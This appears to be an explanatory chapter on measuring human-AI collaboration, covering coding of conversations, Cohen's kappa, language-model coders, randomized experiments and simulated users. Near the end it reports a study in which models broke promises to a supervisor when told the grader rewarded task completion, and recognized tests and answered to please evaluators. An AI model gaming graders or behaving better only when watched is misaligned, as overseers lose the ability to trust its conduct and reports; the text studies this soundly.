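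But the contrarian AI helped in a third task, in which people ranked equipment for surviving a winter crash. Each person ranked the items alone before and after a group discussion. Those who had talked with another person and a contrarian AI improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than those from all-human groups. Groups with two supportive AIs also improved more than the all-human groups, so an AI didn't have to disagree to help. Yan and colleagues would have missed the contrarian AI's benefit if they had measured only safety.

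An AI that is meant to protect people can also make them feel less safe. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* tested one version of a system in which an AI presented junior members' opinions on their behalf. Juniors reported much lower psychological safety than they did without the AI (p < 0.001), since their seniors often disregarded its messages. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it", one senior said. If the heat pump company uses an assistant to pass on the Warsaw colleague's objections, it should check whether the sales director responds to them.

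### Measuring objections on both sides

For a human-assistant pair, the most useful part of psychological safety is how people act on their doubts. An evaluator can measure whether the analyst objects when the assistant is wrong, and whether the assistant keeps a correct answer when the analyst wrongly objects to it.

For the first test, the company plants wrong figures in the assistant's drafts. An analyst who doesn't object may have missed the error or may have noticed it and kept quiet. To tell which, the evaluator later shows the analyst the draft again and, before revealing the errors, asks which figures seemed doubtful the first time. The share of these doubts that the analyst raised in the chat measures how freely the analyst speaks up.

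For the second test, the company gives the analyst outdated information that contradicts correct figures in the draft, so the analyst objects sincerely. This is more realistic than reading a scripted challenge. As with the transport contract, the assistant should keep the figures unless the analyst provides better evidence. The company has to correct the outdated information after the session.

Suppose analysts work with two assistants under the same conditions, with these invented results:

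| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures that analysts doubted | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Doubts they raised | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Wrong figures corrected after an objection | 6 of 6 | 10 of 11 |
| Correct figures kept after a mistaken objection | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 3.9 |

A corrects every mistake that analysts point out, so it would do very well in a test with only valid objections. But it also gives up 15 correct figures, and its analysts raise only half of their doubts. Of the 40 figures tested, 29 end up wrong with A and 12 with B. The company would need to look at the conversations to find out why analysts raise fewer doubts with A. They may find its confident drafts hard to contradict, or they may not want to spoil a pleasant conversation.

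To test whether fear of managers is part of the reason, the company could tell a randomly chosen half of the analysts that their managers will read the chat, and let the managers read it. If those analysts raise fewer doubts than the others, a friendlier assistant is unlikely to solve the problem.

The company should report satisfaction separately, because in a combined score A's higher rating could hide its errors. The company can also ask the analysts to rate A twice, right after the work and again after they learn which figures were wrong. If A's rating falls sharply the second time, the analysts had liked A partly because they didn't know how many mistakes it had left in their report.

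## Coding conversations reliably

To count how many doubts an analyst raises, someone has to decide which sentences are doubts. If two people get different counts from the same conversation, a difference between two assistants may only reflect who read which transcripts. Researchers call sorting remarks into categories "coding". They choose a unit to code, write a codebook, have two people code the same sample separately, measure their agreement, revise the codebook and then code the rest.

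### The unit and the codebook

The unit is the piece of conversation that receives a label.

| Unit | Example from the heat pump company | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Message | One of five progress notes that the assistant posts in a row | Interruptions, timing |
| Turn | All five notes, up to the analyst's next message | Questions, objections |
| Episode of trouble | Everything from "the spring figures" to the corrected chapter | Repair |
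| Whole task | The conversation, the log and the finished report | Who made the decisions |

Whether coders label turns or episodes changes how many repairs they record. If the analyst needs three messages to get "the spring figures" corrected, coders who label turns will record three repairs, while those who label episodes will record one. Labelling episodes takes more preparation, because coders first have to agree on where each one starts and ends. For *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025), three researchers practised linking remarks into threads and added each ambiguous case to their guidebook. By the fourth transcript they agreed closely (κ = 0.89).

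Coders also need to see the surrounding text, since a message like "no, the other one" is unclear by itself. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), coders read each message along with the three before and three after it, without knowing which experimental group it came from. The company should also hide which assistant is in a transcript, because a coder who expects one assistant to be better may interpret its replies more favorably.

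A codebook defines each label and gives rules for borderline cases. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) coded 17,930 turns of conversation between young adults and a GPT-4o agent that helped them reflect on their careers. Coders recorded a "challenge" only if the agent itself introduced a doubt. If a participant voiced a worry and the agent asked to hear more, coders recorded a follow-up question.

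For repair, the company's codebook might include these cases:

- "I meant the March forecast", after a chapter with the wrong figures, is a repair.
- "Now make it shorter" is a new request, unless the brief had already set a length.
- "Sorry for the confusion" doesn't complete a repair if the figures stay wrong.

Most such rules come from disagreements between coders. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), coders labeling logs of people using assistants often disagreed at first about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), coders had to learn to tell a confused student from a frustrated one who just wanted the answer.

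Nepal and colleagues had two people code 40 turns, compare their labels and revise the codebook. The coders then separately coded 100 new agent turns and 100 new participant turns. The second sample has to be new, because coders who have discussed a turn will agree on it even if the codebook is still unclear.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa (κ), which appeared earlier, corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by luck:

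κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of units on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often call values above 0.60 "substantial".

Suppose two coders look for repairs and for questions in the same 200 turns, with these invented results:

| | Repair | Question |
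|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 4 | 94 |
| Only the first says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Both say no | 184 | 94 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| κ | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Each coder finds repair in 10 of the 200 turns, or 5 percent. By chance, both would say yes in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of turns and no in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent, for a total of 90.5 percent. Since they actually agree on 94 percent, κ is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37.

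A low κ for a rare behavior can reflect a real coding problem, though researchers sometimes treat it as a quirk of the formula. Nepal and colleagues' coders agreed on 93 percent of turns for "challenge", but κ was only 0.34, so the researchers also reported a version adjusted for rarity, 2p₀ − 1, which was 0.86. In the invented table, that version is 0.88 for both behaviors, which hides how often the coders disagreed about repairs. At least one coder saw a repair in 16 turns, but both saw one in only 4 of them. The company should publish all four counts and add conversations with planted misunderstandings so that the sample contains more repairs. It should also report this addition, because κ depends on how common the behavior is.

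When there are more than two labels, a full table of both coders' choices also helps to identify which labels cause disagreement. In *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026), two coders sorted 137 texts by AI models into six activities and agreed on 113 (κ = 0.775). Of the 24 disagreements, 15 involved the label "rule-make", so its definition would be the first to revise.

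### Language models as coders

Once two people can apply the codebook, a language model can code the rest if someone tests it first. Nepal and colleagues used the turns on which both people agreed as an answer key. They decided in advance to accept a model for a label if its κ against the key came within 0.05 of the κ between the two people. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro passed for ten of the twelve labels. It failed on the two rarest, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 for those.

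The answer key leaves out every turn on which the people disagreed, and those were probably the hardest. The models' higher scores, for example 0.97 against 0.72 for restating what the participant had said, therefore don't show that the models code better than people. Claude Sonnet 5's score of 0.85 on "challenge" is based on only a handful of turns, because both people had found very few challenges.

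Older models did much worse on rare labels. In *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on medical students' conversations with a simulated patient. On the four most common labels, GPT-4o's κ was between 0.55 and 0.75, while the κ of BERT, a smaller model, was between 0.84 and 0.93. Part of this gap may exist because BERT was trained on already coded examples, while GPT-4o received only instructions. On some of the rare labels, every model's κ was close to zero.

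High raw agreement can also mislead when the coder is a model. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), a model agreed with people on 93 percent of cases for one theme, but κ was only 0.20. Sampling ten answers per case raised agreement to 97 percent and κ to 0.49. Some ideas are hard to code even when they aren't rare. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), three language models coding psychological safety reached an average κ of only 0.33 to 0.44.

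Even a coder with high accuracy can give a badly wrong count. Suppose 30 of 1,000 turns contain a repair, and the model finds 24 of them but wrongly marks 39 other turns as repairs. It labels 95.5 percent of the turns correctly, yet its count is 63 repairs, more than twice the true number. The company should therefore calculate precision and recall for each label, as with the assistant's questions.

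A person can also check the doubtful cases. Li and colleagues sent a turn to an expert if their trained model labeled it with low confidence or gave it a rare label. The expert reviewed 44 of 500 turns in about 45 minutes, which raised κ from 0.62 to 0.66. This method misses rare behavior that the model labels as something common with high confidence, so the expert should also read a random sample of the other turns.

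### Three attempts to predict performance

*Predicting Teamwork Performance Using a Large Language Model* (Kartigueyan and Salisbury, 2025) used automated coding to predict whether pairs of people would succeed at a game in which one player defuses a virtual bomb while the other reads out the manual. The conversations came from ten YouTube videos. On 128 remarks the researchers had labeled by hand, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified the type of repair or grounding 80.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o 48.5 percent. The paper gives no figure for agreement between human coders.

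The pairs defused the bomb in 30 of 63 attempts. A statistical model predicted the outcome of each attempt from the difficulty of the puzzle and three features of the talk, including how often players repeated each other's words. It was right for 14 of the 16 attempts set aside for testing, or 88 percent. Always predicting failure would have been right for 52 percent of all attempts. Repeated tests on different parts of the data gave a lower average accuracy of about 73 percent.

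Even 73 percent may be too high. The researchers chose the three features by comparing successes and failures in the full dataset, including attempts later used for testing. The same pair could appear in both the training and test data, so the model may have partly learned to recognize which pairs tended to succeed. One pair, for example, failed all six of its attempts.

In *Can Dialogue Features Help Predict Team Performance?*, Georgila, Gordon and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California used recordings of US Navy officers in a combat simulation. Experts had scored each six-person team from 1 to 5 on 11 aspects of its work. The researchers predicted the scores for 16 conversations from features such as the number of turns and requests. They compared their typical error with the error from always guessing 3.

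| Score | Error of the best model | Error of always guessing 3 | Standard deviation of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Error correction | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Passing information | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Proper phraseology | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Stating priorities | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best model for each of the 11 scores beat a constant guess of 3. A fairer baseline is to guess the average score, which produces an error of roughly one standard deviation. Against that baseline, the model was much better on error correction but hardly better on phraseology. The researchers picked the best of six models for each score after seeing the errors, so some of the advantage is probably luck. Features based on automatic labels predicted the scores about as well as those based on manual labels.

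These scores mostly describe the communication itself. Predicting brevity from the number of words per turn is almost circular, and the study doesn't test whether talk predicts how well a team defended its ship.

*Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath, 2025) analyzed 222 transcripts of three-person teams rescuing victims in the video game Minecraft. Software found 12 topics and sorted the transcripts into eight clusters by topic. The researchers could predict a transcript's cluster with 47 percent accuracy from its first tenth and 76 percent accuracy from its first third.

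Those percentages measure how accurately the opening of a transcript predicts its cluster, not the team's performance, despite the paper's title. The clusters were related to the teams' scores (p = 0.0008), but the paper doesn't report how accurately the opening predicts a score. It also gives no baseline for the percentages. Guessing among eight equal clusters would be right 12.5 percent of the time, but if the clusters were unequal, always guessing the largest could be right much more often. Practice may explain part of the link with scores, because each team played twice and most clusters contained mainly first or mainly second games.

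None of these studies analyzed conversations with an assistant. The search-and-rescue experiment included AI advisors, but the researchers left out the data on them. The three studies show that software can extract useful labels from team talk, but they provide little evidence that those labels predict results for new teams.

### Computing a hundred features at once

Evaluators can avoid building measures from scratch by using the Team Communication Toolkit, a free Python package that also calculates the turn-taking index for messages. According to its *Introduction*, Xinlan Emily Hu of the Wharton School developed the toolkit, which computes more than 100 features from a table of conversations, speakers and messages. Some features describe a single message, such as its length or sentiment. Others describe a speaker or a whole conversation, such as how equally people contribute words.

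Researchers who build their own features can get different results depending on small design decisions, according to the University of Pennsylvania, which counts 164 features in the Team Communication Toolkit. Shared definitions address this problem, but the toolkit also makes it easy to test everything. By default, it calculates the average, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of each numerical message feature, and the toolkit's *Worked Example* warns that this can produce an "(overwhelmingly) large number" of statistics.

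Suppose the company computes 164 features for 20 analysts, and none is actually related to the grades of their reports. If the features were also unrelated to each other, about eight would still pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance. The strongest would typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with the grades, higher than nearly every genuine correlation in research on human teams. The company should therefore choose a few features before it sees the grades, and test any other promising ones on new conversations.

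The toolkit has an option that removes features that largely duplicate each other. It also removes any feature that is zero in more than 90 percent of cases, which could include repair. The company should keep the behaviors it chose in advance, even if they are rare.

### What follows what

Counts ignore order. Ten corrections followed by ten corrected drafts give the same totals as ten corrections that the assistant ignored before producing ten drafts on other topics. Sequence methods record what comes next. The simplest measure is a transition probability:

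P(B after A) = times B directly follows A / times anything follows A

Saqr, Misiejuk and López-Pernas (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI*, used this method on 122 conversations in which 49 students had a language model create network datasets, such as links between countries. The students had to specify the structure they wanted, check the result and ask for corrections. The researchers gave their prompts six labels:

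- Instruct: tell the AI what to do.
- Context: explain the topic or what the data represent.
- Specify: state a requirement, such as the number of links.
- Disagree: reject the output or ask for a correction.
- Agree: approve the output.
- Request: use polite wording, such as "please".

A prompt could have several labels, listed in the order they occurred. Two researchers tested the scheme on 105 prompts, and their agreement (κ) was above 0.60 for every label. One of the researchers then coded the remaining prompts.

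Students began with an instruction in 84 percent of the conversations. An instruction led to a specification 45 percent of the time and to context 31 percent of the time. After disagreeing, students specified something in 53 percent of cases and gave a new instruction in 34 percent. Saqr and colleagues summarize the pattern as "instruct, serve, repeat", with little negotiation.

The transitions had no clear relation to performance. Students with high grades went from disagreeing to specifying 16 percentage points more often than those with low grades, but no difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Prompt length was also unrelated to grades (r = 0.04, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.21). Disagreements were rare, so the study could easily have missed a benefit from following them with something specific.

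The method also reveals less about collaboration than the percentages suggest. The researchers coded only the students' prompts, so the sequences omit the AI's replies. Because the 289 prompts contained 726 labels, more than 70 percent of the transitions between labels occurred within a single prompt. A sequence such as "instruct, then context" therefore often describes how a student wrote one message rather than how a conversation developed.

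Simple transitions also link each step only to the one just before it, so they can't connect a correction in the second turn to the return of the old figure in the twelfth. The company should code both sides of the conversation and choose a few sequences that matter, such as a correction that leads to a changed draft. For delayed effects, it can use the earlier test with planted misunderstandings.

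Kartigueyan and Salisbury tested one sequence, in which one player offered information to establish understanding and the other repeated it. This read-back was more common in successful attempts, but the evidence was weak after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.06).

### Errors peculiar to assistants

Software can misclassify the polite phrases that assistants often use. The Team Communication Toolkit's *Question (Naive)* counts a sentence as a question if it ends in a question mark or begins with a word such as "do", "have" or "don't". It therefore counts both "Would you like a chart as well?" and "Have a look at the table below." The toolkit's *Conversational Repair* looks for words such as "sorry", so an assistant that apologizes often will appear to ask for clarification often.

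People can make similar mistakes if the codebook is too broad. In Nepal and colleagues' main study, the career agent praised or reassured participants in 52 percent of its turns. But when people coded a sample, about 40 percent of what they counted as praise or reassurance was a brief marker such as "Great". Shaikh and colleagues found that assistants produced too many acknowledgments, which gave a false impression of understanding. The company can give routine phrases their own label and recalculate its results without them. It should also read 100 randomly chosen sentences that the software counted as questions.

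Long replies are also hard to code because one reply can contain many moves. The career agent's turns averaged only about 41 words in the main study, yet across both studies a turn contained 2.8 kinds of move on average. An assistant's 2,000-word draft may contain an assumption, a warning and two decisions, and a coder who can choose only one label will miss most of them. Coders should be able to give a turn several labels or divide it into parts. To check a model coder, a person can mark every move in 30 of the longest replies and see which ones the model missed, especially in the middle of a reply. The company should also compare totals per task, since a wordy assistant has more sentences in which to ask or acknowledge something.

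The work an assistant does between messages needs labels too. Georgila and colleagues' scheme has separate labels for requests that someone fulfilled through an action. In one exchange, an officer suggests questioning an unidentified aircraft, a second officer acknowledges the suggestion and a third radios the aircraft. For an assistant, the action may be a file edit it never mentions. The company can have one person code 20 conversations without the log of the assistant's actions and another code the same 20 with it. If their labels differ much more often than two coders' labels usually do, coders need the log for every conversation.

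Finally, a model may judge conversations by similar models poorly because it may share their habits and blind spots. Nepal and colleagues had models from two companies label every turn. In the main study, agreement between the two models (κ) ranged from 0.70 to 0.89 for the ten labels compared. The results therefore depend little on the choice of model, but both models could still make the same mistake.

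People have to code part of the material without seeing the model's labels, as one of the human coders did in *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026). The study examined how 60 models respond to pressure from users. Agreement between models and the study's author ranged from κ = 0.21 to 0.87, depending on the label. The author's first attempt at coding was also imperfect, and after the author reviewed it, agreement with the other human coder rose from 0.33 to 0.83 on one label.

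The company should check the model coder's accuracy separately for each assistant, because an overall figure would hide a difference between them. Suppose assistants A and B each ask 50 unnecessary questions, and the coder comes from the same model family as B. If the coder misses 10 percent of A's and 30 percent of B's, it will count 45 for A and 35 for B. To detect this, people who don't know which assistant is which can code a sample of each assistant's conversations for comparison.

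## Testing whether a communication behaviour improves results

Careful coding shows the heat pump company how often an assistant asks, confirms or repairs, but not whether these behaviours make the reports better. To find that out, the company has to change a behaviour deliberately and compare the results. Ordinary conversations aren't enough, because the way people talk to an assistant also depends on what they are working on.

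### What usage logs leave open

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, over two weeks in April and May 2026. A language model sorted them by how much was at stake. An "ephemeral" task is private and easy to undo, while a mistake in a "high-stakes" task could do severe legal, financial or public harm. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones. Users also worded high-stakes requests more precisely.

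Comparing long conversations with short ones therefore partly means comparing contracts with birthday messages. The table uses invented results for 200 conversations to show how this could mislead the company.

| Task | Short conversations | Of these, with a serious error | Long conversations | Of these, with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine summary | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
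| Market report | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Both | 100 | 16 (16%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |

Long conversations have fewer errors within each kind of task but more errors overall, because most long conversations are about the harder task. Analysing the tasks separately corrects for this difference in difficulty. But even among market reports, a conversation may be long because the analyst is careful or because the assistant keeps making mistakes.

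The study also has no independent measure of results, such as whether the contracts held up. The language model did judge whether "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user down, led to something useful such as a clarification. Friction occurred in 49.7 percent of conversations. When users responded by challenging the assistant's reasoning, the outcome was judged productive 81.5 percent of the time. But people tend to challenge the assistant when they know enough to see a flaw, and that knowledge may be what helped, so training analysts to challenge it more may not improve results.

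The labels are uncertain too. Shao and colleagues raised the model's agreement with their own judgments from 56 to 100 percent, but they measured this on the same ten conversations per label that they had used to revise its instructions. They also received only totals for groups of similar conversations, so they couldn't follow individual conversations from start to finish.

Logs are still a good source of realistic tasks and of ideas to test. In 56 percent of the conversations that involved a task, the task could affect outsiders, be hard to undo or do serious damage, so an experiment that uses only trivial tasks would miss much of what people do with assistants.

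### Randomizing the behavior

In an experiment, the company can give the same model two sets of instructions and randomly assign each analyst to one version. In one version, the model is instructed to ask more questions, confirm its understanding more often or report more while it works. If the company compared two different models instead, it couldn't tell whether the behaviour or the models' abilities caused a difference in results. It should also run both versions during the same weeks, in case the provider updates the model.

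Both versions need a general reminder to work carefully. Otherwise the company would have the same problem as with PARLEY's repair instructions, where a reminder alone might have been enough. The company also has to check that the "asking" version asks more questions than the other. If it doesn't, the experiment hasn't tested the effect of asking them.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful model for this kind of test. In the experiment, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, with an assistant's help. For a random half, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. One of the three answers each person received met every requirement in their brief, and the other two each broke one, for example by offering installation in two weeks when the limit was one week. The researchers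 assembled all the answers from prepared paragraphs, so neither group had a more capable assistant.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed answers where the person named the error | 38% | 30% (not significant) |

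People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also accepted more flawed answers. An evaluator who measured only satisfaction would have recommended the questions without noticing this problem.

The increase from 39 to 52 percent may overstate how many more errors people missed after answering questions. Without questions, the assistant picked an option at random wherever the brief left a preference open, so people had more reason to request a change. Someone who asked for a different kind of lock hadn't accepted the answer unchanged, even if they had missed the error. The same problem affects another comparison in the study. People who had answered questions accepted 60 percent of answers with an error in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 percent when the error was elsewhere, where the assistant had again guessed their preference.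 The shorter reading time still suggests that people checked less. Because the researchers wrote the answers in advance, the experiment can't show how many errors a live assistant would avoid by asking. The company needs to measure both the errors that questions prevent and the errors that analysts then overlook.

### How many people and how many tasks

Before any experiment, the company could look for a correlation between a conversation measure and the quality of reports. The number of human-assistant pairs it needs depends on how strong a correlation it expects:

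N = ((z_α + z_β) / C)² + 3,  where C = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Here r is the expected correlation. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, z_α is 1.96. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation if it exists (the study's power), z_β is 0.84. C is the correlation after Ronald Fisher's transformation. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* explains that this transformation gives the correlation an approximately normal distribution with a variance of 1/(N − 3), which is where the 3 in the formula comes from.

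For r = 0.13, C is 0.131, so the formula gives (2.80 / 0.131)² + 3, or about 460 pairs (463 without the rounding). The table applies the formula to correlations that Marlow and colleagues found in human teams.

| Correlation with performance | r | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Information elaboration, observed | 0.43 | 41 |
| All communication, corrected | 0.31 | 80 |
| All communication, observed | 0.27 | 106 |
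| Number of messages, observed | 0.13 | 463 |

The uncorrected correlation of 0.27 is a better guide for planning than the corrected 0.31, because the company's graders won't be perfectly reliable. With only 80 pairs, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.27 is about 68 percent. Human-assistant pairs may not show either value.

The formula also gives a rough number of analysts for an experiment with two groups of equal size, if r is the correlation between an analyst's group and the result. If the groups differ by half a standard deviation, r is 0.24 and the experiment needs about 130 analysts.

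The company needs fewer analysts if each one works with both versions, since a strong analyst then raises the scores of both. They should use the versions in random order, because analysts get better with practice. Even then, after a few sessions with the asking version, an analyst may learn to mention the Warsaw office without being asked, which would make the ordinary version look better than it is. The company can check for this by comparing only the first report from each analyst.

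Ten reports from one analyst also tell the company less than one report from each of ten analysts. The same is true of tasks. If everyone writes about Poland, the experiment may show that questions help with Poland, perhaps because that brief happened to be vague. The uncertainty in the average effect has two parts:

standard error² = s²/N + t²/K

N is the number of analysts and K is the number of tasks. The standard deviation s measures how much the difference between the versions varies from analyst to analyst, and the standard deviation t measures how much the true effect varies from task to task. Suppose s is 15 points, t is 4 points, and the company wants to detect an improvement of 5 points. With four tasks, the standard error can't fall below 4/√4 = 2 points however many analysts take part, so the power can't exceed about 70 percent. With 24 tasks and 96 analysts, the standard error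 is 1.7 points and the power is about 82 percent.

Zheng and colleagues rotated 18 errors across six decisions, showing each error to 20 people. Their statistical model accounted for some decisions being harder than others, but not for questions helping more with some decisions than with others. Their results are therefore less certain for other decisions.

### Feedback that made teams talk more

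An experiment can also change a conversation without clearly changing the result. In *tAIfa*, Almutairi, Bai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 54 people to 18 teams of three, which chatted on Slack. Each team did three survival tasks, with ten minutes in each to rank items by how useful they would be. After each task, all the teams saw their scores and the experts' ranking, and 10 of them also received feedback from a language model, both as a group and privately to each member.

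The feedback drew on seven measures of communication: similarity of language style, emotional tone, each member's share of the words, use of each other's expertise, use of words such as "we", the flow of turns, and how well the talk stayed on task. Several of these resemble measures the company might program into a dashboard.

| | Task 1, before any feedback | Task 3, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
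| Minutes of discussion, with feedback | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| Minutes of discussion, without | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Turns per person, with feedback | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Turns per person, without | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Task score, with feedback | 44% | 56.7% |
| Task score, without | 40% | 45.8% |

In the last task, teams with feedback talked 35 percent longer than teams without it, and their members took 32 percent more turns. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in turns isn't good evidence that the feedback had an effect, because those teams already took 29 percent more turns before receiving any. The tests also seem to treat members of the same team as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. A rough calculation that counts each team as one observation gives p = 0.10 for discussion time.

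The 11-point difference in final score was not significant (p ≈ 0.37). *Teaming in the AI Era* (Almutairi, 2025), a summary of a doctoral project, gives preliminary scores of 60.4 percent for teams without feedback and 62 percent for teams with it. It calls this an improvement but reports no significance test. Its discussion times match the averages in the full paper, but its scores don't. The full paper's scores average about 45 and 50 percent over the three tasks.

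We don't have good evidence that the feedback improved performance in either version. We also can't conclude that it had no effect, because with 18 teams the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 40 points or more in the final score. Almutairi and colleagues suggest that the feedback focused on how people talked and gave them no help with the ranking itself. People who received feedback also reported working harder. If the company had judged the tool only by minutes and turns, it would have concluded after the third task that the tool worked.

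### Simulated users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many developers have a second language model play the user. The simulated user can work through hundreds of briefs overnight and repeat them whenever the assistant changes.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides some support for this shortcut. It compared simulated users with people in 909 conversations involving mathematics tutoring and document writing. When the simulators had a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. Because this measures only agreement in order, a simulator could rank assistants roughly correctly and still make all of them look too good.

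Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this kind of inflation in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. In their study, 451 people and 31 simulators played customers of an airline or an online shop, with the same customer service agent and the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks when people played the customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8 percent.

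The simulators were easier to serve because they volunteered details, stayed polite and seldom complained. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people. Only 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent for people. People often gave only part of the necessary information and waited for the agent to ask for the rest. In the market report, a simulated analyst might mention in its first message that Warsaw can't start before June. The company would then conclude that the assistant's questions were unnecessary, although a real analyst might have mentioned the date only when asked.

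Simulators also rated the agent more favorably than people did, especially on how human it seemed and whether they would use it again. When Zhou and colleagues tried to make one simulator more realistic by rewriting its instructions to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more human, but it became less similar to people overall. The people in their study were playing a role, so real customers might differ from the simulators in other ways.

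Similar problems occur in training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and tested them with 283 people. People preferred the copy trained with an ordinary role-playing model to the untrained assistant 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred a copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages 58 percent of the time. In Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks, however, simulators trained to imitate people were less realistic than the best general models, possibly because they had trouble following detailed instructions. A simulator that works for one purpose therefore needs to be tested again before it is used for another.

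Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. The company can use simulated analysts to find faulty briefs and obviously bad versions of the assistant, but it needs real analysts for the final comparison.

### When the measure becomes a reward

Training with a simulator can also raise an assistant's score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored higher in conversations with that simulator, but people noticed no improvement.

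The same can happen if developers reward an assistant for asking questions. *Asking What Matters* trained a small model to ask about incomplete bug reports. The reward had to include a penalty for asking about facts already in the report. Otherwise, the model could earn credit for useless questions, such as asking for the exit code when the report said the program had stopped with exit code 1.

Another part of the reward was for questions that the user could answer. Without that part, the model asked 2.5 questions per task, but the agent that used the answers solved only 24.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 22.4 percent when no questions were asked. Counting questions would have shown a large change in behavior, although the success rate rose by only 2 percentage points. With the complete reward, the model asked 3.0 questions per task and the agent solved 36.8 percent, about as many as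 it solved when GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per task. A simulated user gave all the answers, so people might find some of the questions harder to answer than these results suggest.

A model may also learn to look for whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automatic process that scores its work in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

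Each copy then worked on a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. What the model had learned about the grader therefore changed the later version's behavior much more than the earlier version's.

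These were unfinished versions of an older model, and the task wasn't about questions or repairs. But the result suggests a risk for any measure in this field, because an assistant trained to confirm its understanding might do so mainly where it expects someone to count confirmations. Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recognized such a comparison as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted, so good behavior in an obvious test is weak evidence.

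Developers can reduce the risk by rewarding correct finished work and penalising use of the user's time, instead of rewarding each question. The company should keep some briefs and measures out of training. After any further training, it should repeat the experiment with people, because a measure that predicted good reports before may no longer do so.

### A complete experiment with analysts

Suppose the company wants to know whether its assistant should ask questions before drafting a market report. It prepares two versions of the assistant with the same model, files and tools, and instructs both to work carefully. One version must also ask up to three questions before it starts, but only questions that the files don't answer and whose answers would change the report.

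The company writes 24 briefs based on requests from its own logs, covering different countries and products. For each brief, it plants eight facts as in the launch-plan exercise, four known only to the analyst and four found only in the files. It also adds four phrases that the assistant could misunderstand. In six of the briefs, the text already explains what those phrases mean, so asking about them would waste the analyst's time. The graders check 20 points in every finished report.

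| What the graders check | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The report uses a fact that only the analyst had | 4 | The launch is in June or later |
| The report uses a fact that was only in the files | 4 | The budget includes a new transport contract |
| An ambiguous phrase has its intended meaning | 4 | "Units" means complete heating systems |
| Ordinary work is correct | 8 | The market total matches the trade statistics |

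The last row is there because an assistant could handle the planted material well and still make routine mistakes. To measure how closely analysts check the work, software also changes two figures in the first draft before the analyst sees it. Before the graders read the report, the company removes any of these errors that remain.

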